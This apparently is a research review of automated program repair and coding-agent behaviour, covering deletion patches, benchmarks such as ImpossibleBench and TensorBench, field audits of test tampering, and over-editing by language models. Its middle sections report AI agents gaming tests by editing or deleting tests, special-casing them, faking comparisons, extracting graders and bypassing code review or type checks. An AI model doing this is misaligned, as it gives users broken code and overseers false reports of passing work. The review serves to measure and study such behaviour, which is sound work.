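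Le Goues and colleagues think that deleting a feature may be acceptable when a vulnerability is severe and no human operator is available, and that removing rarely used code can sometimes improve security at little cost to users. In their 2012 paper, they compare this to running a system in a safe or read-only mode. The comparison is fair with respect to lost functionality, but an operator who switches a system to read-only mode knows what it can no longer do, whereas after GenProg's patch `str_replace` silently fails to replace single characters.

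A deletion is harmless if the program still does what its owners want on every input it will actually receive. Passing the tests doesn't show this, since both good and bad deletions passed them. In one of the Java builds, jKali found two deletions that each made the same crashing test pass. One removed an assignment, exactly as the developer had done, while the other removed the instruction that saved the data.

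Evidence from outside the tests had to justify each good deletion, and some of it was stronger than the rest. PHP's and Python's developers had decided that they no longer wanted the deleted code. Openldap's list of tags covers every legitimate request. A day's traffic to one website is weaker evidence, because it would miss a feature that people use only at the end of the year.

Traffic is an even poorer guide when the deleted code is a safety check. Users may eventually complain about a missing feature, but ordinary users won't notice that the program now accepts input the check used to block, because they don't send such input. Replaying normal traffic would probably not have revealed the hole in libtiff.

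A program can do without some checks, however. The web server lighttpd would not start if its configuration file contained a setting it did not recognise, and the generated patches let it start by removing the check. Qi and colleagues compare this to the common practice of switching off a program's internal checks once it is in use. They still count the patches as incorrect, because the developers' fix added support for the new settings.

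In the discount example, disabling the branch would be the right repair if the shop had withdrawn every code and left `RATES` empty, because the correct fix would then give no discounts either. While HALF is still valid, disabling the branch might be defensible for one night if the crashes were stopping sales and nobody could reach a programmer, but someone would have to tell the shop that it was overcharging customers with a valid code. Tests 1 and 2 would pass in either case.

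## Do today's coding agents delete or weaken tests?

GenProg and Kali could change only the program, but a coding agent can usually edit the tests too. If it skipped Test 2, a report of "no failing tests" would not show it. Researchers have given agents tasks they could pass only by cheating, and have separately searched ordinary work for signs of tampering. Some leading models of 2025 cheated on those tasks about half the time or more. In ordinary work, the best estimates of serious tampering are about 1–2% of runs, or lower.

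### Tests that contradict the task

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, took existing coding tasks and altered their tests to contradict the written description. They made two versions of each task. The one-off version changes the expected answer in a single test. The conflicting version keeps the original test and adds a copy that expects a different answer. If the shop's request says that the checkout should ignore unknown codes, the two versions might be:

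- **One-off:** Test 2 becomes `total([10, 20], "OLD") == 31`.
- **Conflicting:** Test 2 stays as it is, and a new test requires `total([10, 20], "OLD") == 31`.

A function that follows the description fails the one-off version. In the conflicting version, any function that returns the same ordinary number every time for the same basket and code will fail, whether or not it follows the description.

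The language model Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the alterations, and some might have left the task solvable. For the SWE-bench Verified tasks, Zhong and colleagues ran the altered tests on the human fix and the untouched program, and dropped any alteration that either one passed. This removed 8.8% of the one-off alterations and 3.4% of the conflicting ones. They also dropped tasks whose human fix did not work in their setup, which left 349 tasks in each version. Another 103 tasks came from LiveCodeBench, a collection of self-contained algorithm problems. It has no standard solutions, so they did not check those alterations.

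The instructions told agents to prioritize the description over the tests, not to change the tests, and to stop and explain if a test was wrong. In the SWE-bench tasks, the agents could still read and edit the test files. They could submit several times and received feedback on failed tests. Any pass counts as cheating, so the ideal score is zero.

A pass shows that the agent broke the specification, but not necessarily on purpose. One task was to replace outdated option names with current ones in the code that Django, a web framework, uses to pass settings to a database. The altered test instead required an outdated name to take priority when both were present. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote code that did this and justified it as backward compatibility. Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether the model had misunderstood the task or made an excuse. Misunderstandings probably explain few of the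 passes, though, because almost no passes remained when the researchers hid the tests.

### How often the models cheated, and how

GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones. Claude Opus 4.1 cheated on 50% of the conflicting tasks and OpenAI's o3 on 49%, while the average for all eight models was 38%. When the agents were allowed only one submission, the average was 33%, so repeated failure seems to have led some of them to cheat.

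GPT-5 cheated only 2.9% of the time on the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks, but this figure and the SWE-bench figure come from different setups. On SWE-bench, the agents could run commands and edit files. On LiveCodeBench, the model saw the tests in its prompt and submitted code without any tools, so it had no test file to edit. The rates also varied widely with the wording of the prompt, access to the tests and the option to stop and ask for help. They therefore describe how late-2025 models behaved in particular setups, not a fixed rate of cheating for each model.

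The researchers had Claude Opus 4 sort the successful cheats into four methods:

- **Editing tests**, despite the instruction not to.
- **Special-casing** the tests.
- **Changing how comparison works**, so that a returned value counts as equal to whatever the test expects.
- **Keeping a hidden record**, such as a count of earlier calls, so that the same input can produce different answers.

On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder, an open-weight model from Alibaba, edited the tests in more than 79% of their cheats. GPT-5 and o3 used each of the four methods more than 14% of the time. On the one-off tasks, the OpenAI models mostly special-cased, while the others again mostly edited tests. Special-casing suits a one-off task because the altered tests are still consistent with one another, so a program can pass them all by giving one wrong answer, whereas passing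 contradictory tests takes a more elaborate method.

Of these methods, editing the test can do the least damage here, because the original test is wrong. Suppose an agent correctly fixes the discount function and changes the 31 in the one-off test back to 30. It has disobeyed its instructions, but the shop ends up with a correct program and a correct test. If the agent instead special-cases OLD, it leaves the test file untouched, but a customer who enters that code pays 31 for a basket worth 30.

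The researchers' example of test editing is like the harmless case. An altered test for scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, wrongly required that an object and its copy not share a particular class. Claude Sonnet 3.7 reversed the requirement and added a comment explaining why the original was wrong. The benchmark counts this as cheating, as it would count deleting the test. Its rates therefore measure how often agents disobey the instructions in order to pass, which is broader than how often they hide a fault.

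In *ImpossibleBench*, models cheated more on impossible versions of easy tasks than on impossible versions of hard ones. Zhong and colleagues suggest that an agent may have to understand a large project before it can find a shortcut. However, *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites a benchmark by Kunvar Thaman in which models that did not cheat on standard tasks sometimes did so on harder variants. The two findings may be compatible. Cheating can become more likely when a task is too hard for a model to solve honestly, but the tasks in *ImpossibleBench* have no honest solution at any level of difficulty.

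### Have newer models improved?

Anthropic also tests its models on impossible coding problems. According to *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, that model cheated on 37.5% of them, a lower rate than any earlier model's. When the prompt discouraged cheating, it cheated on 20.0%. The rates for Claude Opus 4.6 were 45.0% without that prompt and 37.5% with it. Anthropic uses its own problems, so these rates can't be compared with those from *ImpossibleBench*, but they suggest an improvement from one Claude model to the next.

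METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, found much more cheating in a different setting. Rogero reports that Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at an early version of the MirrorCode tasks. In June 2026, METR reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated on METR's software tasks more often than any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup.

Much of the cheating counted in these figures was looking for the answers, not tampering with tests. Opus 4.6 tried to extract the grading criteria from the testing software. GPT-5.6 Sol used its intermediate submissions to reveal a hidden test suite. The company Cursor had a model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at SWE-bench Pro, and the reviewing model classified 63% of the successful ones as having retrieved a known solution. A copied human fix makes the benchmark score meaningless as a measure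 of skill, but it may be a good patch, and it does not damage the program as a weakened test or a special case can.

The evidence on whether more capable models cheat more is mixed. In *ImpossibleBench* they generally did, although Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Sonnet 3.7. OpenAI's models improved less in this respect between generations. Cursor also found that more capable models cheated more, except among the GPT models, but SpecBench, a benchmark of long coding projects, found that they cheated less. METR's result for GPT-5.6 Sol is somewhat at odds with Cursor's exception for GPT models.

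No single trend therefore holds across developers and benchmarks. Cheating on impossible tasks has declined within the Claude family, which is encouraging, but Opus 4.6 cheated on 45% of Anthropic's problems and tried to cheat on about 80% of MirrorCode attempts, so the setting can matter as much as the model. Rogero finds clearer evidence that models have become more sophisticated at cheating, using longer and more elaborate sequences of steps.

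### Tampering in ordinary work

Most programming tasks do not come with tests that contradict them. Write *q* for the share of tasks that no honest patch can pass, *p* for an agent's cheating rate on those tasks, and *r* for its rate on all the others. Its overall rate is then:

$$qp + (1-q)r$$

An agent that cheats on 54% of impossible tasks may still cheat very rarely in everyday use. If one task in fifty is impossible, and an agent cheats on half of those and on nothing else, it cheats on 1% of all tasks.

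Agents sometimes cheat on solvable tasks too. Zhong and colleagues also used language models to flag possible cheating on the original benchmarks. They read some of the flagged attempts and found that most were cheating, including by editing tests and special-casing.

In *TensorBench*, Yan and Kjolstad (2026) measured tampering under a rule that could have rewarded it. They gave seven agents 199 tasks on Scorch, an open-source framework for computing with large arrays of numbers. All but five tasks asked for a new feature, and the agents were supposed to write tests for it. A run passed if the test suite, including the agent's changes to it, produced no failures and no errors. An emptied test suite would meet this defect-free goal.

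Two language models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, then judged all 1,393 runs. They looked for existing tests that had been weakened or deleted, new tests that would pass whatever the code did, new tests that did not use the requested feature, and patches with no real content. If an agent ran on the same model as one judge, only the other judge's verdict counted. For the remaining five agents, a verdict counted only if both judges agreed.

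| Model behind the agent | Runs with a verdict | Weakened an existing test | Added a vacuous test | Adversarial overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 199 | 0.5% | 7.0% | 1.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 138 | 0.7% | 2.9% | 0.7% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 188 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 196 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 199 | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 112 | 1.8% | 17.9% | 5.4% |
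| Qwen3-Coder | 141 | 1.4% | 25.5% | 17.0% |

In total, the agents weakened tests in about eight of 1,173 runs. An "adversarial" verdict required a substantial pattern, such as weakening more than one existing test, and five of the seven agents received it in at most 1.5% of their runs. The higher rates for Gemini and Qwen3-Coder came mainly from vacuous new tests, such as one that calls the new function without checking its result. Such a test doesn't hide a fault that an older test had reported, but passing it is no evidence that the feature works.

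The audit probably understates how often agents would weaken tests during a repair. The task descriptions told agents not to run the test suite, and even Claude Opus 4.7 ran tests in only 33 of its 129 successful runs. An agent that never sees a test fail has little reason to weaken it. Depending on the agent, between 16% and 45% of patches broke at least one existing test and left it failing, perhaps because the agent did not know it had broken anything. In a repair, by contrast, the agent often starts with a failing test and may run it many times.

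The judges may also have missed some cases. Their disagreements left 220 runs without a verdict, 87 of them from Gemini. In *ImpossibleBench*, an older judge, Claude Opus 4, flagged only 57% to 65% of the known cheats on the SWE-bench tasks. Newer judges may do better, but a low rate from a language-model audit still depends partly on what the judge can detect.

### What agents do in real sessions

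In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026), the AI research organisation Transluce used a language model to review 8,600 real coding-agent sessions from a public collection called SWE-chat and from its own staff's work. One behaviour it looked for was monitor evasion, in which an agent weakens or bypasses a check on its work without the user's permission. This covers tampering with tests, but also merging code without a required review.

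Transluce found severe monitor evasion in 1.9% of the SWE-chat sessions. It counted a case as severe if it was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as putting unreviewed code into use. To filter out false alarms, it then used a second model to generate arguments against each severe verdict. Monitor evasion covers much more than test tampering, so the rate of severe test tampering must be lower than 1.9%. That rate doesn't include milder tampering.

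One user's sessions accounted for almost half of the severe cases, possibly because that user had written explicit rules for code review. The average may therefore overstate the risk for a typical user. But many sessions had no check for an agent to evade, so the rate among sessions with a check must be higher.

The agents often justified weakening a check as practical, particularly when they considered the change small. One considered fixing the type errors in some test files but switched off type checking for those files instead because it was quicker. Others left out failing tests, saying that the failures involved unrelated files or had existed before. They seldom checked whether this was true, and the reviewers usually could not tell.

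Transluce's instructions to the judge allowed an agent to correct a wrong test, provided the test could still detect the fault it was meant to detect, whereas *ImpossibleBench* counted every edit to a test as a violation. By Transluce's standard, an agent could change an expected total from 31 back to 30, but deleting the line that checks the total would be tampering.

### Commits and pull requests

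In *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, Hora and Robbes (2026) analysed more than 1.2 million commits (saved sets of changes) made in 2025 to Python, JavaScript and TypeScript projects. Of the commits by coding agents, 23% added or changed test files, compared with 13% of the others. Writing a new test counts the same as weakening an old one, so these figures are not evidence of tampering. The comparison also combines projects with very different habits.

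Among commits that changed tests, Hora and Robbes found that 36% of those by agents added mocks, compared with 26% of the others. A mock is a stand-in for something the program depends on, such as a database or an online service. It makes a test faster and more predictable, but if it behaves differently from the thing it replaces, the test can pass while the real program fails. For example, a test of the discount function that used a made-up version of `RATES` would not reveal that the shop had deleted HALF from the real table. Mocks are normal practice, though, and the study did not measure whether the agents' tests missed more faults.

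*Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) examined whether agents also remove tests by comparing 114,134 merged pull requests from 391 Java projects, 18,375 of them made with an agent's help. Overall, pull requests changed test code about equally often with agents (60.1%) and without (59.4%). Within the same project and for changes of the same size, however, the odds that a pull request changed test code were 1.65 times as high when an agent took part. Projects that use agents a lot evidently differ from those that do not, so simple comparisons such as 23% against 13% can mislead.

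Within the same project, agent-supported pull requests added tests more often than pull requests without detectable agent involvement, but deleted and modified them less often. Their odds of deleting a test were 0.51 to 0.77 times as high, depending on the kind of change. If 10% of the other pull requests in a project deleted a test, roughly 5% to 8% of the agent-supported ones would. When agent-supported pull requests modified tests, they were also more likely to add assertions, the statements that check a result, although an extra assertion may be redundant. One would not expect these patterns if agents were routinely removing tests.

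The data cover only merged changes, so they show an agent's work after people have reviewed and perhaps corrected it. Reviewers might have rejected pull requests that deleted tests, or asked for the tests back. Deleting a test can also be legitimate. Milanese and colleagues cite Pinto and colleagues (2012), who found that when a change made a test fail, developers deleted the test more often than they repaired it, usually because the code it tested no longer existed.

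A test can also become weak if nobody updates it when the program changes. Milanese and colleagues cite a benchmark by Shang and colleagues (2026) in which three coding agents could repair failing tests but did worst on tests that still passed and no longer checked the program's updated behaviour. The agents were guided by failures, which these tests did not produce. If the shop decided that an unknown code should also produce a warning, Test 2 would still pass whether or not the warning appeared, so an agent looking only for failing tests would have no reason to change it.

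## What is a minimal-edit prior, and do models have one?

A repairer can make tests pass by disabling a feature, special-casing a test or rewriting a whole function. One proposed remedy is to give the repairer a minimal-edit prior, a preference for patches that change little. This preference can come from a prompt, a search rule or training.

The simplest version gives each candidate patch a weight that falls with its distance from the original. If *P*<sub>0</sub> is the original program, *P* the patched one and *d* the distance between them, the weight is:

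$$w(P) = e^{-k\,d(P,\,P_0)}$$

The number *k* is positive and sets how steeply the weight falls. The repairer discards every candidate that fails a test and picks the remaining one with the highest weight.

If a repairer always picks the patch with the highest weight, any positive *k* makes it choose the smallest patch that passes. The value of *k* matters if the repairer weighs size against something else, or draws patches at random in proportion to their weights. Each large patch has little weight, but there are far more large patches than small ones. Suppose each additional changed token (a word, number or symbol in the code) multiplies the number of possible patches by *b*. The combined weight of all patches of size *n* is then proportional to (*b*e<sup>−*k*</sup>)<sup>*n*</sup>, which shrinks as *n* grows only if *k* is greater than ln *b*. If *k* is smaller than that, random draws will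 mostly produce large patches.

### Why the original program is evidence

A program in use is mostly right, so its code is evidence of what its owners want, including things they never documented or tested. In the shop's checkout, for example, only the code shows that a valid discount reduces the total.

De Sa, Ilyas and colleagues (2018), in *A Formal Framework for Probabilistic Unclean Databases*, make this kind of reasoning exact for databases. They treat a faulty database *J* as an intended database *I* that has passed through a noisy channel, a model also used in spell checking. The best guess at the intended database is the *I* that maximises:

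$$\Pr(I) \times \Pr(J \mid I)$$

The first factor is the probability of *I* before anyone has seen the data, and the second is the probability that errors would turn *I* into *J*.

The same reasoning gives the exponential weight for programs. Suppose a programmer means to write *n* tokens and gets each one wrong with probability ε, independently of the others, choosing equally among *m* wrong tokens. If the intended and actual programs differ in *d* tokens, then:

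$$\Pr(J \mid I) = (1-\varepsilon)^{n-d}\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{m}\right)^{d} = (1-\varepsilon)^n\, e^{-kd}, \qquad k = \ln\frac{m(1-\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon}$$

With one token in a hundred wrong and ten possible mistakes for each, *k* is about 6.9, so each further changed token makes a candidate 990 times less probable. The more reliable the original program, the larger *k* should be. A first draft that has never run deserves much less deference than a checkout that has served customers for years. (Strictly, statisticians would call only Pr(*I*) the prior. Here the word refers to a preference that the repairer has before seeing any test results.)

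Real mistakes are neither independent nor equally likely, which limits the argument. De Sa and colleagues prove that the most probable intended database is a minimum repair if the rules are weighted heavily enough and the columns are independent. But they weight each change by how plausible the new value is and how likely an error was to turn it into the observed one. Simply counting changes is right only if all changes are equally probable. They also warn that minimality alone doesn't provide enough evidence to find correct repairs. Their earlier system, HoloClean, learned both probabilities from data and cleaned real databases more accurately than tools that minimised changes.

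### Repairing a database by deleting rows

Database researchers have worked out the theory of minimal repair in more detail than anyone has for programs. Chomicki and Marcinkowski, in *Minimal-Change Integrity Maintenance Using Tuple Deletions*, define a repair as a database that obeys all its rules and differs minimally from the original. One of their examples is a table of people and addresses:

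| Name | City | Street |
|---|---|---|
| Brown | Amherst | 115 Klein |
| Brown | Amherst | 120 Maple |
| Green | Clarence | 4000 Transit |

The rule is that each name has only one address, so the two Brown rows conflict. This is a denial constraint, a rule that only forbids certain combinations of facts. Adding rows cannot help, because the forbidden combination would still be there. The only remedy is to delete something. (Correcting an address counts as deleting one row and adding another.)

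Six of the eight possible selections of rows obey the rule. With *k* = 1 and the number of deleted rows as the distance, their weights are:

| Rows kept | Rows deleted | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Brown at 115 Klein, and Green | 1 | 0.37 |
| Brown at 120 Maple, and Green | 1 | 0.37 |
| Any single row (three ways) | 2 | 0.14 each |
| None | 3 | 0.05 |

All six tables, including the empty one, meet the goal of "no contradictory records." Requiring minimal change leaves only the top two, which keep Green's row and one of Brown's addresses. But a row is still lost, and the requirement doesn't determine which of Brown's addresses is right. Chomicki and Marcinkowski's solution is to trust only what is true in every repair. Here that includes Green's address and the fact that Brown lives in Amherst.

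A repairer can satisfy other kinds of rule by adding rows. If every manager must appear in the employee table, the repairer could add the missing manager under an invented name. Chomicki and Marcinkowski point out that this can allow infinitely many repairs, one for each possible name. The same problem arises when a program lacks a feature, since a preference for small changes does little to determine what the new code should do.

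### What counts as a small change?

"Minimal" has more than one meaning even when a repairer can only delete. *From Causes for Database Queries to Repairs and Model-Based Diagnosis and Back* (Bertossi and Salimi, 2015) describes a database of six rows with two conflicts that share a row. Deleting the shared row resolves both conflicts, but so does deleting either of two pairs of other rows, and neither pair includes an unnecessary deletion. All three repairs are minimal in the sense that they delete nothing unnecessarily, but only the first makes the fewest deletions. GenProg's final step, which trimmed unneeded changes from a patch, guaranteed minimality only in the first, weaker sense.

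The unit of measurement can also decide which repair is smallest. *A Logic-Based Framework for Database Repairs* (Fröhlich, Meier and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a warehouse table that lists 4 potatoes and 6 cabbages under the same product number. Deleting either row is equally good if the distance is the number of rows lost. But if it is the number of items lost, the repair must delete the potatoes, even though their row is no more likely to be the mistake.

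For programs, one can count changed lines, changed tokens or changed nodes in the syntax tree, which represents the code as nested expressions. One can also compare only what the programs do. The table applies all four measures to patches for the discount function, including a second correct fix that changes the condition to `if code in RATES:` and behaves exactly like the first.

| Patch | Lines changed | Tokens | Tree nodes deleted or added | Customers whose result changes |
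|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct fix with `RATES.get(code, 0)` | 1 | 6 | 4 | those with an unknown code |
| Correct fix with `if code in RATES:` | 1 | 3 | 4 | those with an unknown code |
| Disabled branch | 1 | 4 | 4 | everyone with a code |
| Special case | 1 | 4 | 4 | those who enter OLD |

Counting changed lines or tree nodes does not distinguish the patches. Counting tokens ranks the disabled branch ahead of one correct fix and behind the other, although the two fixes do the same thing. Measuring the change in behaviour penalises the disabled branch but favours the special case, which changes the program's response to a single code. A repair has to change some behaviour, and a small behavioural distance does not show whether it has changed enough. Skipping the test leaves the program unchanged, so any distance that excludes the test files ranks that patch best.

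Fröhlich and colleagues address a similar problem by separating what a repair must keep from what it should preferably keep. Their framework lets a database's owner name questions whose answers a repair must preserve, much as pass-to-pass tests do for a program. The distance then only ranks the databases that meet this requirement. The empty database satisfies any set of denial constraints, but it would lose the protected answers, so a repair may no longer exist.

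### Small patches and human-like patches

Some program-repair tools had a minimal-edit prior before language models took over the work. DirectFix (Mechtaev, Yi and Roychoudhury, 2015), a tool for repairing C programs, looks for the simplest patch that passes the tests. It turns the program and its tests into a logical formula in which passing the tests is compulsory and keeping each part of the program's original structure is optional. A solver then meets all the compulsory requirements and as many of the optional ones as it can.

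Mechtaev and colleagues hypothesised that simple repairs are less likely to disturb behaviour that was already correct. They illustrated this with a function that checks whether a string contains a given character but stops one place too early. Adding a special case for "?" and "!" passes all three tests. Changing `<` to `<=` also passes them, but it is simpler and fixes the fault for every character. Here the special case is the larger edit, whereas in the discount function it is no larger than the correct fix.

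DirectFix favors simple repairs, while SemFix, an earlier program, ignores simplicity. On 44 faults that both could repair, DirectFix's patches changed an average of 2.31 tree nodes and SemFix's changed 6.36. On a much larger set of tests, 31% of DirectFix's repairs still gave a wrong output somewhere, compared with 54% of SemFix's. This supports the hypothesis that simpler repairs are more likely to be correct, although DirectFix also chooses where to edit in a different way, so size may not explain the whole difference.

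Prophet, by contrast, has a prior learned from people. Long and Rinard, in *Automatic Patch Generation by Learning Correct Code*, trained it on successful human patches from open-source projects. For a patch that makes modification *m* at location *l*, its probability is proportional to:

$$(1-\beta)^{r(l)} \times e^{\,\theta \cdot \varphi(m,\,l)}$$

Here *r*(*l*) is the location's rank in a list of likely fault sites, and β sets how fast the probability decreases down that list. The vector φ contains features of the patch and the surrounding code, and training sets their weights θ. The exponential form is the same as in the minimal-edit prior, but a learned score replaces the distance.

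A fault in PHP made it issue an error message in some situations when it shouldn't have. The correct patch puts a condition in front of the message. A rival patch returns from the function before it has stored its result, and passes the tests because the test that had been failing doesn't check that result. Both edits are tiny, but Prophet ranked the early return lower because its learned model heavily penalizes inserting a return before a later assignment.

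Prophet's first passing patch was correct for 15 of 69 real faults. SPR searches the same patches in an order set by handwritten rules, and its first passing patch was correct for 11. *Angelix* reports that many of SPR's plausible patches still deleted functionality.

### How much do language models over-edit?

A language model has also learned from human code, so we might expect its repairs to be about the size of a person's. Zhu, Lim and Kan tested this in *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026) by planting small faults in 400 working Python functions from the BigCodeBench benchmark, such as changing `<` to `<=` or shifting an index by one. They made one or two such changes to each function and kept it only if its tests then failed. The functions averaged about ten lines. Reversing the changes took a single token edit in half of the tasks and never touched more than two lines.

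Because the researchers had made the faults themselves, they knew a minimal repair for each. Let *C* be the faulty function, *G* the known repair and *M* the model's repair. Their measure is:

$$E = d(M, C) - d(G, C)$$

The distance *d* is the edit distance in tokens, divided by the length of the longer function body. It excludes comments, formatting, and repairs that fail the tests. Zero means the model changed as much as the known repair did.

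In the discount function, the fix with `get` takes 6 edits and leaves a body of 30 tokens, so its distance is 0.20. The full rewrite takes 30 edits and leaves 38 tokens, so its distance is 0.79 and its excess over the `get` fix is 0.59. The disabled branch would have an excess of −0.05, slightly better than the correct fix, so the measure relies on the tests to exclude such patches.

In one striking case, the bug was an off-by-one error, and a one-line change passed all five tests. GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60, which validated the input, converted data types, masked missing values and resampled a curve. Its version also passed all five tests. The researchers gave the same task to 20 models, five times each. Among the models that passed every time, the median number of added lines ranged from 2 to 60, so the task did not require a rewrite.

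The measure agrees well with human judgement. Three experienced developers compared 100 pairs of working repairs without knowing which models had written them. Where they reached a majority verdict, they found the repair with the lower excess easier to review in 94.8% of cases and more faithful to the original in 96.9%. A separate check of 100 repairs with a high excess found unnecessary changes in 79 and a legitimate alternative fix in 17, with four unclear. The measure therefore sometimes counts a valid fix as excess because it differs from the expected one.

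Zhu and colleagues tested each model with a plain request and with one that asked it to preserve the code. These are the results for some of the models with reasoning switched on, meaning that they work through a problem at length before answering:

| Model | Tasks passed, plain | Excess, plain | Tasks passed, preserve | Excess, preserve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.2% | 0.060 | 92.0% | 0.033 |
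| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.2% | 0.075 | 93.0% | 0.059 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.8% | 0.145 | 87.7% | 0.077 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 76.3% | 0.265 | 77.0% | 0.218 |
| GPT-5.5 | 82.3% | 0.299 | 83.3% | 0.159 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.3% | 0.395 | 81.0% | 0.226 |
| GPT-5 | 71.3% | 0.438 | 78.5% | 0.228 |

With the plain request, GPT-5.5's excess was about four times that of Opus 4.7. The two Claude models passed the most tasks in the table and also edited the least, so a working repair evidently doesn't require large edits.

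Neither more reasoning nor a larger model reliably helped. With the plain request, more reasoning slightly reduced the excess for most models, but slightly raised it for Opus 4.7 and made GPT-5.5's repairs more complex. In one family of Qwen models, larger versions passed more tasks, but the excess rose from 0.108 at 14 billion parameters to 0.127 at 32 billion.

### What the extra code does

Models do not always over-edit. In a larger run with five leading models, about a third of the 8,195 passing repairs changed no more than the known repair, and only 530 had an excess of 0.5 or more. GPT-5.5 sorted those 530 into overlapping types:

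| Type | Share | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive generalisation | 64.2% | Added broad validation, checks or fallbacks |
| Data-flow rewrite | 63.2% | Solved the task afresh instead of patching it |
| Contract drift | 34.7% | Changed outputs, side effects or which data the function modifies |
| Feature accretion | 23.6% | Added polish to plots or reports |
| Dependency fallback | 3.2% | Added backup resources or fixed data |

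Contract drift is the most worrying, because it may break something that the tests do not cover. One function was meant to write its measurements to a file, one record per line. GPT-5.5 fixed the planted faults but had the function write a single list at the end. The tests passed, but a program that read the file line by line would probably have failed.

Contract drift was also much more common in large repairs. GPT-5.5 found it in 1.6% of the repairs with no excess and in 36.4% of those with an excess of 0.5 or more. This fits Mechtaev and colleagues' hypothesis. The exact figures are uncertain because five models independently labelled a sample, and their labels for contract drift agreed only moderately.

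Models did not always rewrite more when a fault was harder to fix. Mistakes in the bounds of a slice, which selects part of a list, led to the largest excess (0.353) even though models passed 87.4% of those tasks. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the cause is ambiguity, since a wrong index can look like a missing safety check, which the model then adds.

### Asking the model to keep the code

The plain request ended with "Fix and complete my function." The other version added "but keep as much of the original code as possible". This reduced the excess in all 50 combinations of model and reasoning setting, and the mean fell from 0.195 to 0.131. In a 100-token function whose length stays the same, that is a drop from about 20 unnecessary edits to 13. The wording of the plain request may have contributed to the unnecessary edits, since "complete" could suggest that something is missing.

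The pass rate also rose, by 2.3 percentage points on average, and it improved in 40 of the 50 combinations. So in these tasks the models did not have to sacrifice correctness to make smaller edits. The argument from evidence would lead us to expect this, because all the code apart from the planted fault was known to work. In a program with a missing feature or a bad design, the same request could discourage a model from making necessary changes.

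Stricter wording reduced the excess further in a test on one smaller model, Qwen3-14B:

| Request | Tasks passed | Excess |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 79.0% | 0.123 |
| Keep as much code as possible | 80.3% | 0.074 |
| Find the fault, then fix it | 81.3% | 0.050 |
| Make the smallest possible patch | 80.8% | 0.035 |
| Change at most three lines | 79.3% | 0.024 |

The three-line limit gave the smallest edits but lost most of the gain in correctness. Models respond readily to such prompts, which suggests that they can make small repairs but do not give them much priority by default. Zhu and colleagues also trained models to prefer small repairs without being prompted.

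### How many of the edits were needed?

Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Precise Debugging Benchmark*, found the same tendency with a different measure. They had language models plant up to four one-line faults in each program, then told the models under test to fix them with minimal edits. For each fault, they took the model's edit, combined it with the known fixes for the other faults, and ran the tests. Write *F<sub>i</sub>* = 1 if fault *i* is fixed on this test and 0 if not, *e<sub>i</sub>* for the number of lines its known fix changes, *e* for the number of lines the model changed in total, and *N* for the number of faults. Then:

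$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{e}\sum_{i=1}^{N} F_i\,e_i, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} F_i$$

A model that fixes two one-line faults by changing eight lines has a recall of 100% but a precision of 25%. The published scores are slightly more lenient because they credit up to two extra lines per fault if the model's own fix needs them.

DeepSeek V3.2 with reasoning had the highest pass rate of the nine models, 79.0%, but a precision of only 45.0%. GPT-5.1-Codex passed 76.1% of programs with a precision of 39.7%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 75.7% with a precision of 71.8%. These figures exclude 1,838 easy programs that at least seven of the nine models had repaired perfectly, so they understate how precise the models are on simple faults. On a separate set with longer faults, GPT-5.5 passed more programs than Claude Opus 4.7 (84.3% against 75.8%) but was less precise (60.9%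 against 77.8%).

Without the instruction to edit minimally, precision fell below 60% for every model tested, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's dropped by 40 percentage points. Chai and colleagues conclude that Gemini's apparent precision came largely from following instructions.

Unnecessary edits can also make a repair fail. Of the failed repairs that the researchers inspected, all of which contained some correct edits, 39.2% fixed every planted fault but introduced a new error. This may help explain why asking models to preserve code raised the pass rate in Zhu and colleagues' experiment.

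Models might rewrite a program because they remember a published solution. To check, Chai and colleagues had models reword the original solutions before planting the faults, which should make memory less useful. Precision rose slightly, from 73.0% to about 76%, so memory does not seem to be the main cause of the rewriting.

On 500 of the programs, models had up to three attempts and saw the tests and error messages each time. This feedback helped them fix more faults and pass more often, but their precision stayed the same or fell in most cases. Even Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reached only about 50% precision. Chai and colleagues observed that models often responded to a failed test with another broad rewrite instead of using the error message to locate the fault.

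## Can training make repairs smaller without making them worse?

Asking a model to preserve the code makes its repairs smaller, but someone has to include that request every time. Training could make small repairs the default. It can also make them larger, because the usual reward depends only on the tests, so a rewrite that passes gets the same reward as a one-line fix.

*QiMeng-PRepair* (Ke, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a reward of this kind to train two small Qwen2.5-Coder models to repair short programs in Python and in Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits. It measured edit cost, which is the edit distance in lines between the faulty and repaired programs, divided by the number of lines in the faulty one. As training went on, the models repaired more programs correctly, but the edit cost rose past 0.6, or more than six changed lines for every ten in the faulty program.

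The effect was strongest on Verilog. Before training, the larger model repaired 57.4% of the test programs, and its repair was no larger than the reference fix for 36.7% of all test programs. After training, it repaired 68.4%, but the share with a repair that small fell to 8.5%. The proportion of its working repairs that were minimal therefore fell from about two in three to one in eight.

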